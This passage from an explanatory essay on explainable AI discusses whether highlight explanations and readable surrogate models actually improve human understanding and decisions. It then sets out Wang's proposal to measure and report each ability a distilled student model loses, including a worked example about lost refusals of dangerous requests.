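The highlights weren't surrogates, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. But at 70% overlap, nearly all the benefit had disappeared. Participants often didn't notice. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights, 40% and 37% still said they understood how the classifier worked. Hase and Bansal likewise found no sign that people gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them predict the model's behavior.

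Even good predictions were weak evidence of understanding. With fully accurate highlights, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, but only 12 of them could name the rule. Nine of the 23 named a wrong rule. Their understanding may have resembled the income rule, which matches most decisions but gives the wrong reason, or some may have struggled to put the pattern into words.

Better predictions also don't guarantee better decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Jesus and colleagues (2021) in which human-AI teams sometimes performed worse with explanations than without them. But they also cite one by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which heatmaps helped radiologists working with an AI system identify lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately.

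### Deploying the surrogate and reporting what it loses

If a hospital replaces its network with a readable surrogate, Rudin's objection no longer applies, because the surrogate's rules are the real reasons for the decisions. But the surrogate may lack abilities that the network had and nobody measured. For example, a small decision tree might be as accurate as the network but give every patient at a leaf the same probability, so doctors could no longer tell which of those patients were borderline.

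Wang argues that most research on distillation overlooks such losses. Researchers compare the student with the teacher on one main score, and if the scores are close, they tend to assume that the student has kept the teacher's other abilities too. Wang proposes measuring the loss of each important ability *c* separately:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\bigl[d_c\bigl(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

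Here *D_c* is a set of inputs that test the ability, φ_c records the relevant behavior of the teacher *T* or student *S*, and *d_c* measures the difference between them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The teacher refuses all the dangerous requests, the student refuses only half, and the two behave identically on everything else. They agree on 99.95% of all requests, but if *D_c* contains only dangerous requests and *d_c* is 1 whenever the models differ, the loss is 0.5.

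Wang wants researchers to publish the results in a Distillation Loss Statement. It would describe where the student will be used, its main score, which other abilities matter there, and how the researchers tested them. It would also report what the student lost and why the remaining losses are acceptable. Wang proposes the statement for distilled students in general, but it would work equally well for a readable surrogate that replaces a network.

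Some of a teacher's behavior, such as its mistakes, is better lost, so the goal isn't to preserve everything. Wang acknowledges that many abilities are hard to define or measure, especially when researchers can't see inside the teacher. Any statement of what a surrogate has lost will also leave out losses that nobody thought to test for.
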